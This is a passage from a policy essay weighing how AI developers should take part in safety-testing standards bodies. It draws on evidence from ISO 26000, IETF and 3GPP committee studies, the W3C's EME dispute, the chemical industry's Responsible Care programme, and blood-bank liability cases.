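A developer that expects a weak draft can refuse to help with it. Its name will not appear on the result, and it can spend the time commenting on the draft in public or publishing a better test that anyone may use.

Leaving has a precedent. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes how several important participants, including some major American companies, dropped out of standards work at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Critics had complained that its procedures were not rigorous enough and let through poor or politically motivated proposals. The companies' departure at least shows that large firms will give up their influence over a text if they think badly enough of the process.

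Non-profit organisations can contribute as outsiders. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives them a "monitoring and watchdog function", in which groups with technical expertise and independence assess standards for privacy, security and ethics. But this scrutiny may have limited effect. In the paper's own case study, about 150 organisations adopted A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents communicate with one another, despite concerns of this kind. A good public critique of a one-attempt test could also arrive after buyers have already written the test into their contracts.

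Founding a separate body is more ambitious. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms. His reason, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, was that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the body's board.

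The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes how the body would work. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological risks, deception, and attempts to get around their safety measures. If this worked, it could become a condition of release in the United States. Experts would keep updating the benchmarks, which would be hard on ISO's slower schedule.

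Hassabis bases his case on speed and uncertainty, not on the fear that a developer's name might lend credibility to a weak draft. A separate body would be an odd answer to that fear. Its founders would not have to accept other people's compromises, but they would be more closely identified with its tests than with anything a committee of national delegations produced. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic create the joint body reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), any lenient threshold it set would look like their own choice.

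Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favours less involvement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. This keeps a company from endorsing anyone else's weak test, but it also leaves each developer to set its own threshold and judge whether it has met it, the situation British MPs criticised.

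Staying outside makes sense if taking part would give a draft credibility it otherwise lacks, and if the developer can get its own tests to regulators and buyers in other ways. But if the committee can finish without the developer, the resulting text may be even weaker. Companies also don't have to take the same approach to every standards body. OpenAI takes part in the ISO and IEC committee while working on the new organisation, and it could also publish a stricter test than either adopts.

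### Limit developers' role

The last view is mainly about what governments and standards bodies should allow, rather than what a well-meaning developer should do. Even an honest company has a stake in how strict the rules are, so people who hold this view would limit its role in writing them regardless of its intentions.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, says that solutions to AI's risks will come from the public and government "in consultation with industry" (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who should write them, who should have a say and whom they will protect. He objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules, but he does want developers to contribute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*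 (2025) quotes Cohere's safety framework, in which the company says that it contributes to industry standards through four organisations, one of which it helped to found.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in European law, where the EU gives industry a substantial part in shaping the standards and codes that spell out the AI Act's duties. Industry supplies most members of the European committee that writes the standards. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or don't know that they can. The European Commission can issue its own specifications only if the standards process fails.

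*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains how this happens even when no one is excluded. Writing standards takes a long time and requires technical skill, so large multinationals that can pay teams of experts do most of the work. Smaller firms, universities and non-profits struggle to keep up. The resulting standards may then favour the large companies that the Act is supposed to regulate. Adopting ISO and IEC standards in Europe might make this worse, because the weaker European participants make up a smaller share of those organisations' worldwide membership.

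James Görgen (2026) also objects to leaving enforcement with the companies. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* criticises the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. The accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Under this arrangement, even a strict test might have little effect on a company that failed it.

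Another fear is that developers will make the rules too hard for everyone else, rather than too easy for themselves. Il Foglio's opinion piece *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) raises this fear about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to his company's work and wants governments to require the same of competitors. It invokes the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, bootleggers support it because it brings them customers, and together they get it passed. The piece says that in Amodei's case "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same".

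Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting evaluators costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The large company could sincerely believe in the requirement and still gain from it. Il Foglio's argument is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's motives, since someone concerned only with safety might make the same proposal.

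Such a standard could catch every dangerous model and still drive small firms out of business. A government should look at who sets the threshold if it is worried about lenient tests, and at who pays if it is worried about harm to smaller competitors. Hassabis's plan addresses the harm to competitors by exempting models below the frontier, which The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* interprets as a way around the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption does not prevent a lenient threshold for the models still covered, and it leaves the new body to decide where the frontier lies.

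Limiting developers' role is right if their presence makes standards worse and others can supply what they know. The second condition is hard to meet while independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. A government could require access, or it could question developers and publish their comments without letting them draft or vote. A developer's role would then be much like contributing without a vote, except that competitors who wanted a weak test would face the same restriction.

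### The three factual disputes

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a government should trust companies that profit from the thing they are regulating. Much of the rest depends on three questions that evidence could help to answer:

- whether people without a vote change the text of a standard;
- whether outsiders read taking part as endorsement;
- whether developers' presence weakens standards.

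| View | Do non-voters change the text? | Do outsiders read taking part as endorsement? | Does developers' presence weaken standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and vote | Much less than voters do | No, or not enough to matter | No |
| Contribute without a vote | Yes | Only if the participant votes | No, if they only advise |
| Stay outside | Yes, even from outside the committee | Yes, with or without a vote | No, if developers found their own body |
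| Limit developers' role | Yes, through consultation | The view does not depend on it | Yes |

The entries are the answers that would most support each view, and a developer may not need all of them. If outsiders treat every participant as an endorser but drafters listen only to voters, the developer has to decide whether improving a clause is worth appearing to endorse the standard. The answers may also differ between standards bodies. For example, a committee that publishes its members' objections protects dissenters better than one that publishes only a list of members.

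## Whether participants without a vote change the text

Participants without a vote can change a standard a good deal while a committee is still drafting it. A UN official who had no vote on ISO's social responsibility standard got two new sections added to it. It is harder to establish how much more he could have done with a vote, because participants without one often also lack money, staff and allies, which makes them difficult to compare with voters.

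### Ways to shape a draft without voting

The most direct way for a participant without a vote to shape the text is to write the first draft. Anyone who wants to change a draft has to object, give reasons and find allies, so if the draft requires 59 attempts, that work falls to members who prefer one. Something similar may have happened in mobile telecoms, where companies worked out proposals in private industry groups before taking them to the official committee. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, suggests that some proposals may have been so far advanced by then that opponents would have struggled to reopen them.

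A project leader has to be neutral between countries, but still chooses which compromise wording to try next. Practitioners told Leiponen that the chairs of mobile-telecom committees were very influential. In 2000 Nokia held the most chair and vice-chair posts, with eight, followed by Motorola with five. This doesn't prove that the posts gave them influence, since committees may choose chairs from firms that already lead the industry.

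Test data can also persuade a committee. If a developer shows that a dangerous behaviour appears in 5% of attempts, members will find it hard to defend a test that makes only one attempt, whether or not the developer can vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* also argues for involving government institutes on the basis of their expertise, but their expertise is not evidence that committees take their advice.

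Commenting early helps too, since the text is easiest to change while it is still a working draft. A participant can also go to the voters directly. An association with liaison status could explain to several national bodies why one attempt is too few, and any of them could then raise the objection itself and back it with a vote.

### A UN official and ISO 26000

ISO 26000 is guidance on how organisations should take responsibility for their effects on society. According to *ISO 26000 international guidance standard on social responsibility*, a page from the environment and development research group IIED, the drafting took five years and involved experts from more than 90 countries and 40 international or regional organisations. Each national delegation had one vote, shared by experts from industry, government, labour, consumer groups, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and a mixed group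 that included researchers.

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, was not part of any delegation. In April 2008 he published a framework on what companies owe to people whose rights they affect. *The Impact of the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Representative* (Atler, 2011) compared drafts of ISO 26000 from before and after the framework was published.

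The March 2008 draft was inconsistent about what organisations had to do, with different passages calling on them to support, respect, promote or advance human rights. By June the drafters had made respect for human rights the minimum for every organisation, as Ruggie had. They had also added sections on resolving grievances and on due diligence, meaning the steps an organisation takes to find and prevent harm it might cause. They took the due diligence text directly from Ruggie's framework, and later extended the idea from human rights to the whole standard.

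Ruggie's work also helped settle a dispute about complicity in other people's abuses. Some industry experts had wanted to remove the subject, and the drafters had argued at length over its legal meaning, which differs between countries. Ruggie's framework treated complicity as partly a matter of social expectation, so the drafters no longer needed a legal definition that worked everywhere.

Ruggie had less success with "sphere of influence", a term that earlier drafts had used to define how far an organisation's responsibility extends. He thought a company became responsible by harming people, not by having influence over someone else who did, and he told ISO this in a note in November 2009. The drafters changed some of the text but kept the term, which was well established and had strong supporters.

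This is good evidence that someone without a vote changed the text, because the new sections appeared within two months of the framework and shared some of its wording. However, Atler was a Swedish NGO expert who chaired the group working on human rights, so she may remember the framework's effect as larger than it was. The UN Human Rights Council had also unanimously welcomed Ruggie's framework, which gave him an advantage few evaluators could match. Atler recalls that drafters could end an argument by telling the others to "align with Ruggie". An association of AI evaluators could have to argue for every line, even if its text were equally good.

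### Comments on one draft

Ruggie's case might be exceptional. *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development* (Balzarova and Castka, 2012) examines what happened to ordinary comments, using all 2,052 made on one early working draft of ISO 26000. Nobody voted at this stage. The researchers checked the next draft to see whether the drafters had accepted each comment, rejected it or done something in between. Both researchers coded the same 20% of the comments, and their agreement score was 0.89, which is high for this kind of work.

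Their measure of success counts rejections as well as acceptances. If the drafters accepted *a* of a group's *t* comments and rejected *n*, and *a* is larger than *n*, the score is (*a*² − *an*)/*t*². Industry had 186 of its 683 comments accepted and 131 rejected, so its score is (186² − 186 × 131)/683², or about 0.02. Scores can range from −1, if the drafters rejected every comment, to 1, if they accepted every comment. All six groups scored between 0.01 and 0.03.

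These scores are close together partly because more than half of the comments fell into the middle category, which pulls every group's score towards zero. The table gives the underlying shares, which are easier to interpret, and the number of experts and observers from each group in February 2007.

| Group | People | Comments | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 27% | 19% |
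| Government | 67 | 201 | 23% | 19% |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 30% | 24% |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 28% | 18% |
| NGOs | 63 | 264 | 25% | 14% |
| Researchers, services and others | 77 | 236 | 29% | 20% |

The drafters accepted industry's comments at about the same rate as everyone else's, but industry sent far more of them. Industry made up a quarter of the participants and made about 40% of the comments credited to the six groups. The drafters accepted 186 of industry's comments, against 74 from consumers and 25 from labour. Balzarova and Castka conclude that this volume made industry the most influential group.

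Expertise seems to have helped too. The drafters accepted most of what consumer representatives proposed for the clause on consumer issues, and rejected more of what other groups proposed for it. Labour representatives had similar influence on labour issues. An evaluator might therefore have more influence on how to elicit a dangerous behaviour than on how a company should organise its board.

But consumer representatives failed to get third-party certification, in which an outside body would check that an organisation complied. They raised it repeatedly, industry opposed it, and the drafters mostly rejected their comments. ISO had dropped certification before drafting began, after finding that the groups disagreed about it, and by the time people were commenting on clauses it was too late to win the dispute. A safety-testing standard would face a similar dispute over independent checks.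 NGOs did, however, get the standard to cover how organisations govern themselves, over industry's objections.

A simple count of accepted comments gives a corrected sentence the same weight as a certification requirement. About 53% of the comments were aimed at improving the content, and many of these were about clarity or length. The study also stops at the next draft, but ISO later accepted references to many outside guidelines that the drafters had rejected at this stage.

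For a developer thinking of giving up its vote, the study's main limitation is that all six groups had some connection to a vote. An industry expert and a consumer expert could each try to influence how their country would vote later, and the drafters knew this. The study is therefore evidence that industry had no special advantage per comment at a stage without voting, but it does not show whether drafters would have listened as carefully to people with no influence over any country's vote.

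### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. *Governance, Process, and Getting Things Done* explains that the IETF has no formal membership and that people take part as individuals. The IETF decides by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes.

Anyone may post a draft to the IETF. A working group debates it by email and at meetings held three times a year, and the group's chair judges whether there is rough consensus. The IETF doesn't define rough consensus exactly, but people often describe it as the dominant view of the group, with support from well over 51% of active participants. If the chair finds consensus, the group gets a last call for comments. A steering group of about 20 people then reviews the draft, asks the whole IETF for comments, and can send the draft back if it is not satisfied.

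Suppose 20 people are active in a group, and 12 want one attempt per test while eight want 59. The 12 would win a simple majority vote. Under rough consensus, the chair has to decide whether 60% is enough, and might ask the two sides to keep talking. The eight can delay the draft, though they can't veto it, so the others have a reason to offer them a concession.

Simcoe (*Standard Setting Committees*, 2010) studied how much this bargaining slowed the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a business. Companies' share of participants rose from about 50% to over 80%. Simcoe measured how long each of 2,601 drafts took, using only drafts that had been revised at least once. For each working group, he also calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

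A working group might be slow because its subject was hard or because companies were fighting over money. To separate these causes, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing as standards. These documents go through the same process but give companies much less to fight over. The average standard took 774 days and the average unendorsed document took 595. The gap was wider in groups with more company participants. Each extra percentage point of company participation added about 7.8 days to the time for a standard, so the 30-point rise would have added about eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group.

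Standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed about five months more in Simcoe's main estimate. He suggests that these authors had less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, or offer to license its patents, while a university researcher usually works on only one or two standards. But when he compared documents within the same group, the extra delay fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that commercial conflict slows standards down.

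The IETF has published standards written by academics who had no company behind them and no formal vote. But corporate participants have no vote there either, so these cases don't show how much influence a non-voter has on a committee where others vote. An academic who persuades a third of an IETF group can delay a draft. A liaison organisation at ISO can also object, but even if some national bodies agree with it, the others can outvote them.

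Delay also doesn't measure whose text survived. An author who waited five extra months may have lost the important clause, or kept it by refusing to give in. Simcoe's main comparison leaves out unpublished drafts, about 40% of the total, so it cannot show whether academics' drafts failed more often. Delay may be riskier at ISO, which cancels projects that overrun.

### Money, staff and allies

Many organisations hardly use their formal right to take part. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes specifications for mobile networks, had more than 300 member firms in 2000. New work needed the support of at least four members. Leiponen counted 363 new work items that year and found that only 58 firms had joined the coalitions supporting them. Ericsson took part in 39 coalitions and Motorola in 34. In 2001 and 2002, only 42 firms asked for changes to specifications in their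 own name, alone or with others, and Ericsson made 364 such requests by itself.

Membership alone did not make firms equally influential, but some of the quiet firms may not have wanted influence. Leiponen thinks most members were there to learn where the technology was going, so it would be a mistake to assume that every quiet firm tried to change the text and failed.

She also found that firms with more connections to other members through industry groups outside 3GPP tended to be more influential inside it, even after controlling for firm size, patents and other factors. Her data came from a single period, so the connections might have produced the influence or the other way round. In *Competing through cooperation*, Leiponen (2006) followed firms over time and found that taking part in outside consortia increased their contributions to new specifications. The evidence that alliances also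 helped firms get their change requests accepted was more tentative.

Those connections are expensive. Leiponen lists 35 wireless organisations that Motorola belonged to in 2002, and estimates that taking part in each could cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff. A small evaluator would struggle to take part in even one committee. If an engineer spends a quarter of her time on a 36-month project, her employer loses nine months of her work. A large developer can absorb that, but an evaluator with ten staff may have to turn down a model it would otherwise have tested.

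Good evidence may not make up for a lack of allies, either. Leiponen describes a study by Weiss and Sirbu (1990) of how standards committees chose between competing technologies. A technology had a better chance if the firms behind it were large and submitted many written contributions, while technical superiority did not seem to make a significant difference. Evidence might matter more in safety testing, because a committee can check how often a behaviour appears more easily than it can settle which of two network designs is better. However, a company that would have to pay for 59 attempts may be reluctant to run the check.

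More recent figures from 3GPP resemble those from ISO 26000. According to ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024), Huawei submitted 95,411 contributions between 2016 and June 2024, with an approval rate of 39%. Nokia submitted 54,892, with an approval rate of 37%. Huawei therefore had roughly 37,000 approvals and Nokia 20,000, nearly all of the difference being due to Huawei submitting more. Both companies are among the three largest contributors, so their approval rates may not be typical of smaller firms.

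Qualcomm (2022) objects to judging companies by such counts because working groups often mark a paper only as "noted" even when they accept its idea, and because many later submissions merely correct a specification. Qualcomm is one of the companies being compared, so it has an interest in the counting method. Its objection is still reasonable, and it also applies to participants without a vote. A committee might mark an evaluator's paper on rare behaviours as "noted", then put the 59 attempts it proposed into a draft under someone else's name.

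A lack of funds and staff also kept groups, especially those from developing countries, out of ISO's work on social responsibility. IIED urged ISO to do more about this and to create conditions in which people could actually use their opportunities to take part.

Under Regulation 1025/2012, its law on standardisation, the European Union can fund European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, if they meet the conditions in Annex III. The law also requires European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate these groups' participation, but at CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards for the AI Act, national bodies cast the votes. A consumer organisation funded in this way can afford to send an expert but has no vote. A national consumer group may have a say in its country's vote but no money to prepare. Comparing what happens to their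 comments would help separate the effect of money from that of voting. Attendance figures would not help, because an expert can go to every meeting and have all her proposals rejected.

### How to measure influence on AI testing standards

A study of AI testing standards could start with the share of comments that a committee accepts from each type of participant. It would need to group experts both by whether they come from a voting country, an observer country or a liaison organisation and by whether they are developers or evaluators. Otherwise, if evaluators had a low acceptance rate, researchers couldn't tell whether the committee was ignoring evaluators or people without a vote.

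The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose the committee accepts 30% of comments from participants with a route to a vote and 20% from those without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 comments from each group. They would need more if a few organisations wrote most of the comments, because comments from one organisation tend to be accepted or rejected together. Labour representatives made only 89 comments on the ISO 26000 draft that Balzarova and Castka studied.

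Researchers would also have to judge how much each comment mattered. For a safety test, they could estimate how much an accepted change reduces the chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. Raising the number of attempts from one to 59 could reduce that chance greatly, while defining "attempt" more clearly might reduce it slightly or not at all. A non-voter that got ten definitions improved but failed to raise the number of attempts would have little effect on safety despite a high acceptance rate.

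Suppose a non-voting evaluator and three national bodies all ask for 59 attempts, and the committee agrees. The evaluator may have persuaded the other three, or they may have thought of it themselves. Researchers could look for changes that only non-voters had requested, and use dated drafts and emails to trace ideas that later appeared under someone else's name. To allow for expertise, they could ask outside specialists to rate the evidence behind each comment without knowing who had written it. They would also have to check whether each change appears in the published standard, since a later draft may have removed it.

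The best test of whether a vote matters would follow the same people before and after they gained one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's decision to let its staff vote allows this comparison, because the staff had much the same expertise and resources just before and after the change. If committees then accepted more of the staff's technical comments, but not more of other members', the vote would be a likely reason. The comparison would be less reliable if officials approved voting mainly on committees where staff already had influence.

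Balzarova and Castka could do their study because ISO made the comments on ISO 26000 public, which they say it had never done before. ISO and IEC committees have to respond to every comment on a committee draft, so similar records should exist for AI standards, but researchers would need permission to use them.

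## Whether taking part is read as endorsement

Standards bodies usually distinguish taking part from endorsing, but outsiders seldom have the information to do the same. A buyer may see a developer's name on a list of participants without learning whether the company argued for 59 attempts, accepted just one, or missed the meetings. The buyer's impression depends on how the body's rules define membership, what the participant says in public, and how the body advertises its members.

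### Disclaimers and publicity

Some of the clearest disclaimers come from outside AI. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes American fire codes, lists committee members with a note that membership is not in itself an endorsement of the document. IEEE, an engineers' association, lists the people who voted on a standard and adds that they may have voted for it, against it or abstained. BSI, the British national standards body, usually names only the committee, and readers have to ask which organisations sit on it.

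NIST's publications often carry a disclaimer that naming a company does not mean NIST recommends or endorses it. This protects NIST, but a developer worried about a weak test needs readers to know that it is not endorsing the document.

Membership of NIST's AI consortium is weak evidence of a company's opinions. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST takes organisations with relevant technical abilities on a first-come, first-served basis, and each signs a cooperative research agreement. The consortium has six task groups, so a company can be a member without having worked on the draft about testing. Its purpose has also changed since it was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Existing members had to sign an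 amendment accepting the changes, which at least gave them a chance to reconsider.

Participants sometimes blur the distinction themselves. When NIST launched the consortium, the Frontier Model Forum said it was "proud to be a founding member" and praised the Commerce Secretary's leadership. The consortium had not yet produced any tests, so the forum was praising a plan for joint work. But if it later objected to a test the consortium produced, it would have to explain its earlier enthusiasm.

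Standards bodies also have a reason to publicise support more than dissent. In 2017 members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, voted on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). EME lets browsers play films protected by digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying and other uses. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) reports that 108 members voted for EME, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The W3C said it could not reveal how each member had voted, but it published testimonials from supporters, including Netflix and Microsoft.

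Of these 185 members, 77 (42%) did not approve of EME. A member that had voted no had to announce its vote to correct anyone who assumed it approved.

### Responsible Care and the Global Compact

The chemical industry provides better data on what outsiders can infer from membership, because American factories must report their toxic emissions. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

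Responsible Care had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. By the end of the 1990s, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that a company must report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as 1, and a pound of isopropyl alcohol as 1/5,000. If *w* is a chemical's weight and *e* is the number of pounds released, a facility's total emissions are

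*E* = Σ *we*.

Large plants usually emit more than small ones, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector that year. A plant's relative emissions score is its actual emissions minus its predicted emissions, rescaled to allow comparison. Ignoring the rescaling, a plant that emits 120 units when the prediction is 100 scores +20. If it emits 105 the next year and the prediction is 90, its score falls to +15, an improvement of 5. King and Lenox then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to larger ones.

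Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in their sectors. In the main estimates, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies heavily on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the program had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

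King and Lenox write that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies that behave differently look alike. They also note that some managers of socially responsible funds rewarded firms for adopting trade-association standards. These managers apparently took membership as a good sign, although in the chemical industry it was associated with higher emissions than a firm's size and sector would predict.

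Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so it is hard to tell whether membership causes any difference in their results. Later researchers addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect its results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that plants owned by members polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that joining made accidents much less likely. Responsible Care may therefore have improved safety without reducing pollution.

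In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative answered King and Lenox's criticism of the programme by pointing to its new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant average effect of certification on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents.

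| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Relative toxic emissions | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic pollution | About 16% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | Fewer |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No clear average change |
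| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No clear average change |

The last two results complicate King's later view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that impartial evaluation seems necessary for self-regulation to work, though it may be necessary without being enough. The programme still advertises its members' progress. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. The pollution figure covers all members together, so a buyer cannot use it to judge one company.

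The UN Global Compact has a similar problem. Its members promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress. Berliner and Prakash (2015) followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the human rights and environmental measures where progress was costly, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash argue that because the Compact lacked monitoring and enforcement, firms could enjoy the goodwill of membership without making expensive changes.

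Members of these programmes promise to change how they behave, but an engineer who helps a standards committee draft a test makes no such promise for her employer. The studies therefore cannot be used to predict whether a developer on a committee will test its own models more carefully. The reputational worry is also different, because a heavily polluting firm could benefit from Responsible Care's good name, while here a weak AI standard could benefit from the good name of a careful developer that helped to write it.

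However, outsiders can infer little from membership in either case. Membership of Responsible Care was a poor guide to a company's emissions, even though the company's chief executive had signed a self-assessment. A list of committee members gives readers less evidence, since nobody on it has signed anything about the text. These studies measured what companies did, not what outsiders believed, so they cannot show whether readers still take the list as a sign of approval.

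### Two organisations that left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed EME for four years as a W3C member. Under American law, people can face penalties for bypassing DRM even when they are looking for security flaws or adapting a video for disabled viewers. EFF offered to drop its objection if W3C members promised to invoke such laws only when they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. The W3C's leadership rejected this and suggested a non-binding discussion group.

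On 6 July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, overruled the remaining objections and announced that the W3C would publish the standard. EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never asked its members about the proposed promise (EFF, 2017). It lost the vote that followed and resigned in September.

In its resignation letter, EFF accused the W3C of lending "its moral authority" to DRM and of letting large companies impose their will on a body that was supposed to work by consensus. EFF worried that people would think the web's pioneers had stopped caring about openness, but it did not claim that its own membership had made EME look approved. It also wrote that many members' representatives privately thought EME was a terrible idea and hoped their employers were not on the wrong side. If so, an employer's vote was an unreliable guide to its representative's opinion.

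The W3C defended the standard, with Berners-Lee arguing that encrypted content was safer in a browser than in a separate app, according to MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*. The W3C kept EME, and BetaNews (2017) described EFF as the first, and possibly only, member to resign over it. Leaving brought EFF's objection some press coverage, but EFF gave up its place in any later decisions.

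Access Now, a human rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to bring industry and civil society together. Access Now had joined hoping to help establish policies and practices that protect human rights. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it had concluded that the partnership's publications could not match that position.

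The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes were only two years old. She cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a competition to detect deepfakes as an example. The partnership had not taken a side on facial recognition because it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) adds that the partnership published its members' names but rarely disclosed which ones had contributed to a policy paper. Readers therefore usually couldn't tell whether Access Now had helped with a particular paper, objected to it or ignored it.

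Access Now and EFF each left mainly because it had failed to change the body it belonged to. Neither said that its name had lent approval to something it opposed. Other members of the partnership stayed and disagreed in public. At the time, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF were members while leading or supporting bans on facial recognition. In June 2021 Access Now helped launch an open letter demanding a worldwide ban on biometric mass surveillance, with Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, which had both been members when it left.

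A well-known campaigning group can take part without seeming to endorse a weak standard because the public already knows what the group stands for. A developer that wants the standard to require 59 attempts doesn't have that protection if it objects only within the committee. It may also find it harder to criticise the standard publicly, because it could need the other committee members as customers or partners.

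### Legal responsibility for a weak standard

In August 1984 William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey. There was no direct test for the virus yet, but in January 1983 a federal task force had proposed that blood banks test donors for hepatitis B antibodies, because AIDS was affecting many of the same groups as hepatitis B. In one study, 88% of gay men with AIDS tested positive. The task force estimated that about 5% of healthy men outside the high-risk groups would test positive too, so blood banks would have to reject some safe blood.

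The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which included almost every blood bank in the country, opposed the test as too expensive and wasteful of blood. Snyder sued. A jury found the association negligent for not recommending indirect testing and held it responsible for 30% of his $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. Six of the seven judges on the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

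Although the association had never handled the infected blood, the judges held that it owed patients a duty of ordinary care, because the danger was severe and foreseeable and the association had invited people to rely on its standards. It inspected blood banks and accredited those that met the standards. New Jersey's health department accepted the association's reports instead of doing its own inspections when it renewed licences. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's transfusion called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". Hospitals also preferred to work with accredited blood banks. This is good evidence of what regulators and buyers infer, but they were relying on the association's collective judgement and did not need to know which members agreed with it.

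The New Jersey Supreme Court found the association liable because it failed to recommend the test to its members despite the evidence, not merely because it took the wrong side in a scientific debate, lobbied officials or sat on a federal advisory board. The dissenting judge would have held it liable only if it had acted in bad faith. She argued that the association was doing the work of a government regulator, and no government agency had recommended the test either.

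Because every other defendant, including the blood bank, had settled or left the case before the verdict, the judges did not decide whether a member is responsible for a standard that its association adopts, or whether it matters that the member argued for a better one. A blood bank that followed the standard might be sued for its own decision not to test, whether or not it had helped to write the standard.

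A California court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks*. It found that the association owed the patient no duty of care and would not have breached one anyway. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) identifies foreseeability as the patient's biggest obstacle in that case. American courts disagree even about the association's own liability, so a developer cannot draw a firm rule from Snyder's case.

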